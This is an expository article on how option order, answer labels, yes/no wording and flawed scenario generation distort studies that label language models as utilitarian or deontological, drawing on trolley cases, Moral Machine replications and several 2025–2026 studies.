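# Measurement artifacts in classifying language models as deontological or utilitarian

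## How a model's answers become a moral classification

Since about 2020, researchers have put moral questions to large language models, at first to find out whether a model could predict what people would judge right or wrong. This early work includes ETHICS, a set of test questions that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, and Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short history. Other studies treat the model like a survey respondent. Researchers record its answers to many dilemmas and report that it is more utilitarian or more deontological than people are, or than another model is.

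A model's answers to moral dilemmas depend to some extent on the dilemmas, as researchers assume when they use the answers to classify the model as deontological or utilitarian. But the answers can also depend on which option the researcher lists first, or on whether "yes" means saving five people or leaving them to die. When a score changes because of how someone asked or scored the question, rather than because of the model's moral judgment, the change is a measurement artifact. Artifacts can enter at several points between the dilemma and the label.

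### The two theories and the trolley cases

Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Its classic proponents, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater total of good minus bad, summed over everyone, than any other act open to the agent. They counted pleasure as the good and pain as the bad. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong only because of what follows, such as somebody's unhappiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits the classic theory into eleven claims. A person could consistently accept some of these claims and reject others, and a one-word answer to a dilemma is evidence about very few of them.

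Deontologists deny that consequences alone determine whether an act is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar versions hold that some choices are wrong however good their results, and that nobody may make such a choice even to prevent several others of the same kind. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients dying of organ failure by killing one healthy patient for their organs. If the killing has no other effects, a straightforward consequentialist has to approve of it, while a deontologist can forbid it and still accept that it would save more lives than it takes.

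The trolley cases come from the same dispute. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. She compared him with a judge who could stop a murderous riot by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both can save five people by causing one death, yet people readily accept the driver steering towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent one. Foot argued that the driver has to choose between injuring one person and injuring five, while the judge would injure someone to aid others.

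Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander standing next to the switch. She thought it permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley. She then moved the scene to a footbridge, where the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man into its path. Everyone she asked said the shove would be wrong. The number of lives at stake is the same in both cases, so Thomson attributed the difference to the means. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes a right of his even if he lands unhurt. Turning a trolley onto a side track does not by itself infringe anyone's right, because if the trolley missed the man there, the bystander would have done him no wrong.

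In both cases the utilitarian option is to kill one person to save five, and the deontological option is to follow the rule against killing and let the five die. These labels describe the options and do not show which theory, if any, lies behind a choice. Many deontologists would turn the trolley because they think this only redirects an existing threat from many people to one, so "Pull the lever" is consistent with either theory. "Push the man" separates the two better, although some psychologists doubt that even this answer measures a utilitarian outlook.

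### Four ways of asking

The simplest instrument is a yes/no question about a dilemma. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) reused a prompt from an earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl. The prompt mentions the trolley problem by name and includes the question "Should I pull the lever?", with an instruction to answer Yes or No and give the number of people who will die. A Yes counts towards the utilitarian option. Replies that discuss the problem without answering it form one separate category, and refusals form another.

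Other studies describe two courses of action, or two groups of people, and ask the model to choose between them. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother asks for help to die, and the model must choose between assisting and refusing. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two groups they would save when a self-driving car's brakes have failed. A study that accepts only the listed answers uses a forced-choice format.

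On an agreement scale, the model rates how strongly it agrees with a statement, such as a general moral rule, instead of making a choice. Some of these questionnaires come from human psychology, such as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which earlier teams had given to GPT-3. Scherrer and colleagues wrote scenarios instead because they were unsure whether answers to such questionnaires reflect the preferences a model shows in particular situations.

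The remaining instrument scores the reasons a model gives rather than its verdict. Samway and colleagues listed sixteen kinds of reason and classified eight as consequentialist (such as saving the greater number of lives) and eight as deontological (such as treating all lives as equal). A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tagged the reasons in each explanation. The score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

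### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the following token, until the reply is complete. Suppose that after some dilemma the probabilities are 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", with the remaining 0.1 spread over openings such as "I'm sorry". A researcher who asks a hundred times will get about sixty Yeses. A researcher who asks once will get one word, and no hint of the other possibilities. (A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random.)

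These probabilities depend partly on post-training. After its main training, a model only continues text. Developers then train it further on example replies and on people's preferences between replies, which affects its tone, its readiness to refuse and its moral scores. Samway and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after a round of preference training. The model's choices became a little more utilitarian, rising from 0.59 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. Its stated reasons became a little more deontological, falling from 0.04 to −0.10 on the scale for reasons described earlier.

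### From the printed answer to the label

Researchers classify a model's moral tendency in four steps. They record the answer it prints, identify the choice that answer represents, infer the model's stance on the dilemma from that choice, and infer its moral tendency from that stance. An error can occur at any of these steps independently of the others.

The printed answer is one draw from a probability distribution. Two identical copies of the model above, with its probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would give different kinds of answer 54% of the time if each were asked once (1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.54). A study that compares two models on single replies can therefore easily find a difference where none exists.

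**The choice** is what the researcher takes the text to mean. Scherrer and colleagues define the probability of an action as the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Nobody can list all those texts, so researchers collect a number of replies and use a set of rules, or another model, to assign each one to an option. The rules can misread replies. Himmelreich's classifier had to exclude "There is no easy answer" and a few similar phrases because they contain the word "no". OpenAI's o3 used curly apostrophes, which the search pattern for refusals such as "I can't" did not recognise, and this affected 134 replies before it was corrected. Such errors affect some models more than others, so they can be mistaken for moral differences between the models.

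A model's **stance** is its tendency to choose one option in a given dilemma, estimated over many equivalent forms of the question. A single answer is weak evidence of the stance, since the model might choose an option just because it is listed first or labeled "A". Researchers usually address this by varying the form. Scherrer and colleagues presented each scenario with three question templates and two orders of the actions, then averaged the results over the six forms.

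The average alone can mislead. Suppose one model picks an action with probability 0.9 when the action is listed first and 0.1 when it is listed second, while another picks it with probability 0.5 in either position. Both average 0.5, but the first model's choice depends on the order, whereas the second is undecided about the dilemma. To distinguish such models, Scherrer and colleagues compute a consistency score that equals 1 when all question forms give the same probabilities and falls as the probabilities diverge. With these two forms and base-2 logarithms, the first model scores about 0.47 and the second scores 1.

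The consistency score measures a kind of reliability, the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. Reliability always depends on which repetitions are compared. A model may answer an identical prompt the same way every time but change its answer when the options are reordered. The researcher also chooses which question forms to include. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural distribution of question forms to draw from, and that another selection could lead to a different conclusion about the same model.

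**The moral tendency** is the general disposition that the headline names, and the choice of dilemmas affects which tendency a model appears to have. In March 2026 Himmelreich put both trolley cases, written out in full, to GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. In the lever case, each model answered Yes 100 times out of 100. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never answered Yes and o3-mini did so 71 times. A questionnaire made up of lever cases would therefore rank the two models as equally utilitarian, while one made up of footbridge cases would put them far apart, even though both questionnaires could be accurate about their own dilemmas.

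### When a changed answer is not an artifact

Not every change in a model's answers is a fault. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content (2026)* offers a workable rule that the verdict should stay the same when changes in punctuation or wording preserve every morally relevant feature, but may legitimately change when a relevant feature does.

The rule is easy to apply to option order. Printing "pull the lever" above or below "do nothing" makes no moral difference, so if the answer flips with the order, the flip is an artifact. The rule is harder to apply when "pull a lever" is replaced with "push a man". For Thomson, the push infringes a serious right, so the answer ought to change. For a strict act utilitarian, one person dies and five live in either case, so the answer ought to stay the same unless the push has some further consequence. Whether the feature is relevant therefore depends on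 the theories that the test is supposed to tell apart. GPT-4o's fall from 100 to 0 can't be dismissed as an artifact just because the same number of people die in both cases. A change in answer can safely be called an artifact only when no serious moral theory would treat the altered feature as relevant, as with print order.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tried to separate the effects of how a question is presented from the effects of the situation it describes. They asked 22 models each question ten times in every combination of three forms and two orders, then averaged the 60 replies. They then changed the situation by stating the benefit of breaking the rule explicitly, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a relative. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage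 points. Order cannot explain these shifts, because every average included both orders. The 132 participants in a small survey also shifted towards breaking the rule, by about 12 points for the relative, 11 for the vivid suffering and 8 for the explicit benefit.

Still, the models may have responded to the extra or different words in the altered scenarios rather than to the different moral content. A natural control would be to add words with no moral bearing, as *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors? (2026)* does with the same family of scenarios. It is also not obvious that vivid screams should affect the answer when the outcome is fixed, even though people respond to them.

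### One model, two labels

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs (2026)* acknowledges that tests of invariance are better at detecting failures than at certifying success. In a hypothetical questionnaire, each of ten dilemmas involves a harmful act that would save more people. Version 1 asks whether to do the act, and version 2 asks whether to refrain from it. The model answers "Yes" to nine of the ten questions in both versions, and still does so when the researcher reverses the order of "Yes" and "No" on the page.

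| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should one do the harmful act? | Should one refrain from the harmful act? |
| Meaning of "Yes" | Utilitarian option | Deontological option |
| Answers | 9 Yes, 1 No | 9 Yes, 1 No |
| Share of utilitarian options | 90% | 10% |
| Label | Utilitarian | Deontological |

If two teams each ran only one version, and not the same one, they would publish opposite labels, and each could replicate its own result. Pooling the versions gives 50%, which looks like a balanced moral outlook but results from the model's habit of answering "Yes".

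Real models can come close to answering Yes regardless of what the question asks. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, whether to pull the lever, it answered Yes 100 times out of 100. When he asked whether *not* to pull it, with the meaning of each answer written into the options, the model still answered Yes 91 times. On the same two questions, o3-mini went from 100 Yeses to none, as a model with a steady preference for pulling the lever should.

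## Option order and option labels

When a language model is forced to choose between two courses of action, the order of the options and their labels, such as "A" or "Case 1", can affect its choice. Position bias is a tendency to choose the option in a particular place, usually first or last, regardless of what it says. Label bias is a tendency to choose the option with a particular label, regardless of the text that follows. Either can be mistaken for a moral tendency if the utilitarian option appears more often in one position or under one label.

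Option order can almost entirely determine a model's answer. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) gave text-davinci-003, an early version of GPT-3.5, a set of psychology surveys about a thousand times each. On a seven-point political scale, the model chose strongly conservative, the last option, in 99.6% of runs. With the scale reversed, it chose strongly liberal, which was now last, in 99.3%.

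In the footbridge case, by contrast, the model judged the push impermissible in every run before the reversal and in more than 99% of runs after it. Park and colleagues rechecked nine near-unanimous answers this way, and six held.

### Separating position from label

The first option usually has the first label, so a bias towards a position looks the same as a bias towards a label. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that, over 50 questions, chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. The system may have favoured the letter D or the last place on the list, and more questions in the same layout could not have shown which.

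Researchers can distinguish order effects from label effects by moving the labels and the texts independently. The table shows the choices three hypothetical models make between two texts, x and y.

| Layout | Model that always picks the first option | Model that always picks "Case 1" | Model that always prefers text x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Case 1 is x, then Case 2 is y | x | x | x |
| Labels swapped: Case 2 is x, then Case 1 is y | x | y | x |
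| Contents swapped: Case 1 is y, then Case 2 is x | y | y | x |
| Both swapped: Case 2 is y, then Case 1 is x | y | x | x |

Swapping only the option texts changes which text each biased model chooses, so it detects a bias without identifying it. Swapping only the labels changes the choice of the model that follows "Case 1" but not that of the model that follows print order. If both are swapped, each text keeps its label and only the order changes, so only the model that follows print order chooses a different text.

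Outside ethics, option order often affects answers more than labels do, though not on every test. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) tested models after training meant to reduce both biases. On JudgeBench, consistency was 79.0% when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, the two figures were close (62.8% and 66.9%). On legal questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that changing the labels altered the size of a Claude Sonnet model's bias towards the last option, which ranged from 0.310 to 0.477, but did not remove it.

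### The self-driving-car study

The most thorough test of these biases in moral dilemmas started as a replication of *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), which adapted the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In each scenario, the model had to choose which of two outcomes, "Case 1" or "Case 2", was better for autonomous driving. The scenarios covered nine contrasts, including larger versus smaller groups, people versus pets, and young versus old. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B each received 50,000 scenarios, and GPT-4 received 10,000.

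Takemoto used the choices to calculate an average marginal component effect for each contrast. This is the change in a group's chance of being spared when one characteristic changes, averaged over all the others. Most of the models favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as the human respondents had. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern overall. Takemoto also concluded that models might tend to make more uncompromising decisions than people do.

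Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran the Llama 2 7B part and got virtually identical results. They then gave the model the same 50,000 scenarios with small changes in layout. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost every preference. With the letter labels, the model nearly always answered "(B)" when it chose either option. When "Case 2" was listed before "Case 1", the model strongly favoured "Case 1" regardless of the content.

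### A fault in the scenarios

The "(B)" answers made Oh and Demberg suspicious. A model that always gives the same label is ignoring the content, so it should show no preferences across a well-balanced set of scenarios. Yet the analysis attributed strong, statistically significant preferences to it.

The cause was the code that generated the scenarios. Of the 8,342 items that set a larger group against a smaller one, saving the larger group was Case 1 in 6,256 and Case 2 in 2,086. A model that always answers "Case 1" therefore appears to save the larger group in 75% of items, and one that always answers "Case 2" appears to do so in 25%. In general, a model that answers "Case 1" with probability *p*, regardless of content, saves the larger group with probability 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*).

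The other contrasts were also unbalanced, with pets, old people, high-status people, fit people and men each appearing in Case 1 about three quarters of the time. A model that habitually answers "Case 1" will therefore appear to favor large groups, pets, the old and the fit, while habitually answering "Case 2" or "(B)" produces the opposite profile. In the contrast between passengers and pedestrians, passengers were always in one case and pedestrians in the other, across all 24,831 items.

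This may also explain PaLM 2's puzzling results in the original study. The model slightly favored saving the smaller group, people of lower status, less fit people, women, and humans over pets. A lean towards Case 2 would produce all five preferences. When asked why it had saved the smaller group, PaLM 2 often replied that fewer people would die, which was false. Oh and Demberg did not retest PaLM 2, so this explanation is only a conjecture.

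The fault explains less of Llama 2's behavior under the original prompt. It chose "Case 1" in 53% of its valid answers. If that lean were the same in every scenario, the formula implies that the model would save the larger group 51.5% of the time. Any strong preference under that prompt must have had some other source as well, perhaps a lean that varied with the kind of scenario.

Oh and Demberg rewrote the code so that each characteristic was equally likely to appear in either case. The option that saved more lives was then Case 1 in 4,098 of 8,361 items, so a model that always answers "Case 1" would appear to save the larger group 49% of the time. On the new scenarios, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still showed preferences on several contrasts, but many of these differed substantially from those in the 2024 study. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto,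 2026), which tests 75 model configurations, may share the old fault, since it refers readers to the 2024 paper for how it generated the scenarios.

### How often the answers flipped

With the balance restored, Oh and Demberg tested whether four open models would answer the same scenarios the same way when the prompt's layout or wording changed. The eight forms of the prompt included the original, the two swaps, different separators between the parts of the prompt, a question in place of an instruction, "better for you" in place of "better for autonomous driving", and an order never to start a reply with "I". Each form was used with both "Case 1/Case 2" and "(A)/(B)" labels, making 16 prompts. The table shows how often the choice differed from the choice under the original prompt. The rows between the first and last use only the "Case" labels, and the last row covers all 16 prompts.

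| Change | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)/(B)" as tags | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels swapped | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Contents swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Double bars as separators | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| Triple hash signs as separators | 22% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| Same choice under all 16 prompts | 0% | 0.01% | 1.28% | 12.61% |

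Two sets of random answers would disagree about half the time, so disagreement rates far above 50% suggest that the answers follow a rule that ignores content. The highest rate in the study was 97%, for Llama 2 when the options were labeled with letters and the prompt told it not to start its answer with "I". Llama 2 had mostly chosen "Case 1" under the original prompt, but it always chose "(B)" under this one.

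Mistral's two swap results show why label and order effects should be tested separately. The model changed its choice 10% of the time when the labels were swapped and 78% of the time when the contents were swapped, which is roughly what a model that follows print order would produce. Oh and Demberg conclude that Mistral prefers a specific label, but a model with that preference would have changed its choice more often when the labels moved.

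The last row sets a severe standard, since a single odd answer out of 16 disqualifies a scenario. If Llama 3.1 70B's flips had struck scenarios at random, its separate flip rates would multiply out to only about 2% of scenarios with no flip. The actual 12.61% suggests that the flips pile up on certain scenarios and leave others alone. (Some of the flips also come from chance in sampling, and a second run of an identical prompt would have produced those too.)

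To find out which preferences were stable, Oh and Demberg picked about a thousand scenarios for each contrast, in which only that contrast varied. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent on saving people over pets, with an average flip rate of 16%, and on saving more lives, with an average of 22%. In the scenarios about number of lives, swapping the contents of the options flipped 16% of answers, but swapping their labels flipped 73%.

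For the 73% figure, an item counted as flipped unless three answers agreed: those to the original prompt, the altered prompt with "Case" tags, and the altered prompt with letters. Random answers would count as flipped 75% of the time, so the preference for saving more lives had almost disappeared under swapped labels. The layout may be partly responsible, because a list that starts with "(B)" is unusual, and Oh and Demberg suspect that such lists are rare in training data. The preference survived when the print order changed but the tags stayed in their normal sequence.

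Comparison with random guessing also changes the interpretation of the weaker contrasts. Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 70% of the scenarios that set men against women, almost as often as a model guessing at random would. A high flip rate is desirable here because a model with no preference between men and women must still choose a case, and something other than the content will determine which.

### The control test

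Oh and Demberg tested whether the models flipped because they could not follow the task. They used scenarios that pose no dilemma, where people die in one case and the car swerves and everyone lives in the other. With "Case" tags, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare the people 99.35% of the time on average, and none of the models averaged below 88%. With letters, the 70B model averaged 94.12%, while Llama 2 7B fell to 51.30%, which is close to chance.

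| Non-dilemma scenarios | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correct, "Case" tags | 89.50% | 88.35% | 94.26% | 99.35% |
| Average correct, letters | 51.30% | 81.47% | 90.94% | 94.12% |
| Correct under all 16 prompts | 4.03% | 27.35% | 22.85% | 64.52% |

Printing "(B)" before "(A)" lowered accuracy even here, to 48% for Llama 3 8B and 79% for Llama 3.1 70B. With "Case 2" before "Case 1", though, the 70B model got 99.97% right, so its flips on dilemmas with swapped "Case" labels can't come simply from a failure to read the layout.

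Oh and Demberg infer that the larger models understand the task but lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The results support the narrower claim that layout matters most where a model has little reason to prefer either option, as is meant to be the case in a dilemma. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found the same pattern in 41 open models on ordinary multiple-choice tests. When a question whose answer flipped was compared with one whose answer held, the two leading options were typically closer in the flipped question 85% of the time.

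### What counterbalancing repairs and what it leaves

Counterbalancing means presenting every arrangement of an irrelevant feature equally often, so that its effect cancels. For a two-option dilemma, the original layout and one with the two texts swapped are enough. A model that always picks the first option, or always picks "Case 1", then chooses each text once and scores exactly 50%. Telling these two biases apart also requires the layouts in which "Case 2" comes first.

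Balancing the scenarios corrects only the average. OLMo, an open model that Oh and Demberg tested on the balanced scenarios, answered "Case 2" in 99% of items in one version. Its measured preferences were near zero on many of the contrasts, as expected. A reader who saw only those numbers might conclude that OLMo weighed age, status and fitness even-handedly, when it had barely responded to them.

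A model that follows print order, a model that guesses, and a model with firm views that takes the utilitarian option in half the dilemmas can all average 50% utilitarian answers. Their flip rates differ, at 100% for the model that follows print order, about 50% for the one that guesses, and zero for the one with firm views.

A model can use each label equally often and still be affected by option order. Ok and colleagues proved that, when every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's answers across positions equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew of the answers that flip. Suppose two models see every dilemma in both orders, and each picks the first option 56% of the time. Model X changes its choice on 60% of the dilemmas, and on those it picks the first option 60% of the time. Model Y changes its choice on 12% of the dilemmas and always picks the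 first option there. X's excess over an even split is 0.60 × 0.10 and Y's is 0.12 × 0.50. Both come to 0.06, although X changes its choice on five times as many dilemmas.

An even split between labels does not rule out sensitivity to option order. On the balanced scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B chose "Case 1" 46% of the time and "Case 2" 53%, but it changed 19% of its choices when the two cases swapped contents. GPT-3.5 had a similarly even split (46% and 49%), but Oh and Demberg ran the layout changes only on open models, so the flip rates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on these scenarios remain unknown.

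### Measurements on newer models

Order effects are smaller in some tests of later models, but they persist. In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put 12 models from 2024 and 2025 in the role of android characters in the video game *Detroit: Become Human* and showed the options at each decision in every possible order. Their stability score is 1 when order has no association with choice and 0 when order determines the choice. Scores ranged from 0.925 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.988 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

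A high average can still hide a reversal in a particular dilemma. In one scene, o3-mini chose to take a gun from its violent owner 64.4% of the time when that option came first and 39.0% when it came second. A study that used only one order would have reported a majority for or against taking the gun, depending on the order.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured position effects in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on established moral dilemmas. The yes/no part of the study separated the effect of an answer's position from the effect of the word "yes" or "no". Both Gemini models favoured the answer printed first, while all sizeable position effects in the Claude models favoured the last. Printing an option's answer first made Claude Haiku 4.5 an estimated 33 percentage points less likely to choose that option, based on incomplete data. The same model could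 favour the opposite position with other pairs of labels, so no fixed correction for "Claude" or "Gemini" would work.

Reasoning before answering reduced the bias in some cases. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's maximum reasoning setting, its lean towards the last answer fell from 13 points to 2. Huang also found that response biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and almost disappeared where it strongly favored one answer. Ordinary multiple-choice tests show the same pattern.

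The least stable results come from a test of rankings. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for every pairing of seven moral principles such as physical care, fairness and loyalty, using six sets of examples and both orders. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4, all with reasoning switched off. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the places where no consistent ranking existed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same results in both orders for three of its six sets. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

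A ranking of seven items counts as changed if even one near-tie reverses, so 26 out of 30 does not mean that most individual choices flipped. Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six sets. Four of the five models then produced a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. The more troubling result is that for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

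## Yes/no questions

A yes/no question has no list of options to reorder or relabel, but the researcher still has to decide what "yes" will mean. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this decision could reverse a model's moral advice.

### People and chatbots compared

Cheung and colleagues ran four studies. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In 13 of the dilemmas, a cost-benefit calculation conflicts with a moral rule, as in deciding whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In the other nine, self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water during a drought. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, all since replaced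 by newer models.

In the thirteen dilemmas about rules, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and they favored this more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the group dilemmas, but that result seems to depend heavily on which course required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic course about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action. When it required none, such as staying in a job you hate but that helps many people, they chose it 99.25% of the time.

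In the second study, with 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions so that the same course of action called for a "yes" in one version and a "no" in the other. Most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" to both, so they gave opposite advice depending on the wording. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the only exception among the models.

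The third study used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The same problem could be worded as whether to leave an important call to help a roommate, or as whether to stay on the call and not help. The wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points among the 491 participants. In the four models, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

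In the last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, which only continues text; the version tuned to work as a chatbot; and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases, and the other two did not. Centaur also had extra training, so extra training in general cannot be the cause. They conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models for chatbot use.

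That is a reasonable reading, although it is based on one family of models. The pretrained model's lack of bias is also weaker evidence than Centaur's, because random guessing would favor neither acting nor holding back, and neither "yes" nor "no". A model that guessed at random would therefore pass both tests without understanding the dilemmas.

### How both biases imitate a moral theory

Omission bias and a lean towards "no" are easy to confuse because "no" usually means doing nothing, but they affect a model's moral label differently. The table shows how a researcher would classify two hypothetical models, one that always answers "no" and one that always prefers inaction.

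| Utilitarian option | Question | Model that always says "no" | Model that always prefers inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To act | Should one act? | Deontological | Deontological |
| To act | Should one hold back? | Utilitarian | Deontological |
| To do nothing | Should one act? | Utilitarian | Utilitarian |
| To do nothing | Should one hold back? | Deontological | Utilitarian |

The usual trolley question belongs in the first row. Saving the five requires an act, and the researcher asks whether to do it. Both models are classified as deontological, although neither used a moral rule to answer. Dilemmas for the bottom two rows are less familiar but not hard to write. For example, an official has promised to publish a report and then learns that publishing it would do more harm than withholding it. Keeping the promise requires an act, and the utilitarian option is to do nothing.

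Cheung and colleagues wrote several of their stories in action and omission versions, which let them distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for following rules. Dolan reports that the models favored inaction whether or not the action would have broken a rule, which a deontologist who takes promises seriously would not do.

A lean towards "no" is a measurement artifact, because no serious moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question calls for a "yes" or a "no". Omission bias could be a real moral tendency, since many deontologists hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But when a test contains only dilemmas in which acting breaks the rule, it is a mistake to interpret a model's preference for inaction as a general tendency to follow rules.

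The evidence on omission bias is fairly limited. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that Cheung and colleagues used only 13 paired stories, took them from research on people, and tested few model families.

### What flipping the question leaves open

If a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of an act, and "no" again when asked whether it opposes the same act, the answers conflict, so something besides the act has influenced them. The model may have an answer-word bias toward "no". It may favor the last option in the prompt, since the instruction usually ends with "yes or no". Or it may avoid giving an affirmative verdict, whether the code for that verdict is "yes", "A" or "1". Verdict attachment is a preference for giving the affirmative verdict that remains after the effects of words, labels and order have been balanced out. A model that avoids affirmative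 verdicts would have negative verdict attachment.

In an ordinary yes/no question, "no" is at once a particular word, the last answer listed and the negative verdict, so a lean towards "no" could come from any of the three. Asking the flipped question reveals that the answers conflict, but it gives only one number, which cannot separate the three causes. The studies by Cheung and colleagues therefore show that most of the models leaned towards "no", but not which of these causes was responsible.

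In research outside ethics, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In English, the models favoured "no", whether it expressed agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. A general reluctance to agree should appear in all three languages, so the results fit better with a bias towards the English word "no". But GPT-4o-mini mostly answered "Yes" under both wordings of Himmelreich's lever case, so this bias is not universal.

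Researchers can remove this kind of bias without knowing its cause. *RBCorr* (2026) compares the average log-probabilities that a model gives to "Yes" and "No" over a set of questions for which each is correct equally often. The gap between the averages is the response bias, which the method corrects before the model answers. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a researcher would have to create the balance by including every dilemma in both wordings. Even then, the correction would apply to the combined effect of the word, the position and the verdict in that one format, without separating them.

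### Separating the word from the position

Huang designed a much larger set of questions to distinguish the three. The study, first posted in July 2026, used 20 dilemmas taken almost entirely from Cheung and colleagues' materials. It tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most of them at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. Each trial was a fresh conversation at the same temperature. Some models refused two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

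Huang first estimated each model's stance without yes/no questions, by asking it to rate how acceptable each of the two courses of action was. The questions used two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings and both directions of the scale, for a total of 24 per dilemma. The graded stance, θ, is the average difference between the two ratings after rescaling, and runs from −1 (fully deontological) to +1 (fully utilitarian). If a model gives the utilitarian option 7 out of 10 and the deontological option 4, the difference is +0.3.

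These ratings were fairly steady. For a given dilemma, they typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms of the question, while every configuration's stances across the dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the 2 available points. However, a θ of +0.3 may not express the same strength of preference in different models.

The second step was a pair of yes/no questions that differ in one word. One asks "Do you APPROVE" of the utilitarian option and the other "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p(+) be the probability of choosing the utilitarian option when "yes" supports it, and p(−) the probability of choosing it when "no" supports it. Huang combines them in two ways:

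- stance: z = p(+) + p(−) − 1
- bias: b = p(+) − p(−)

Suppose p(+) = 0.3 and p(−) = 0.9. The stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = +0.2, a mild lean towards the utilitarian option, and the bias is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. A researcher who asked only the first question would report that the model is 30% utilitarian, and one who asked only the second would report 90%. The bias equals the model's overall rate of "yes" answers minus its overall rate of "no" answers. Here the model answers "yes" 30% of the time to "approve" and 10% of the time to "oppose", which averages to 20%. It answers "no" the other 80% of the time, so the difference is −60 percentage points.

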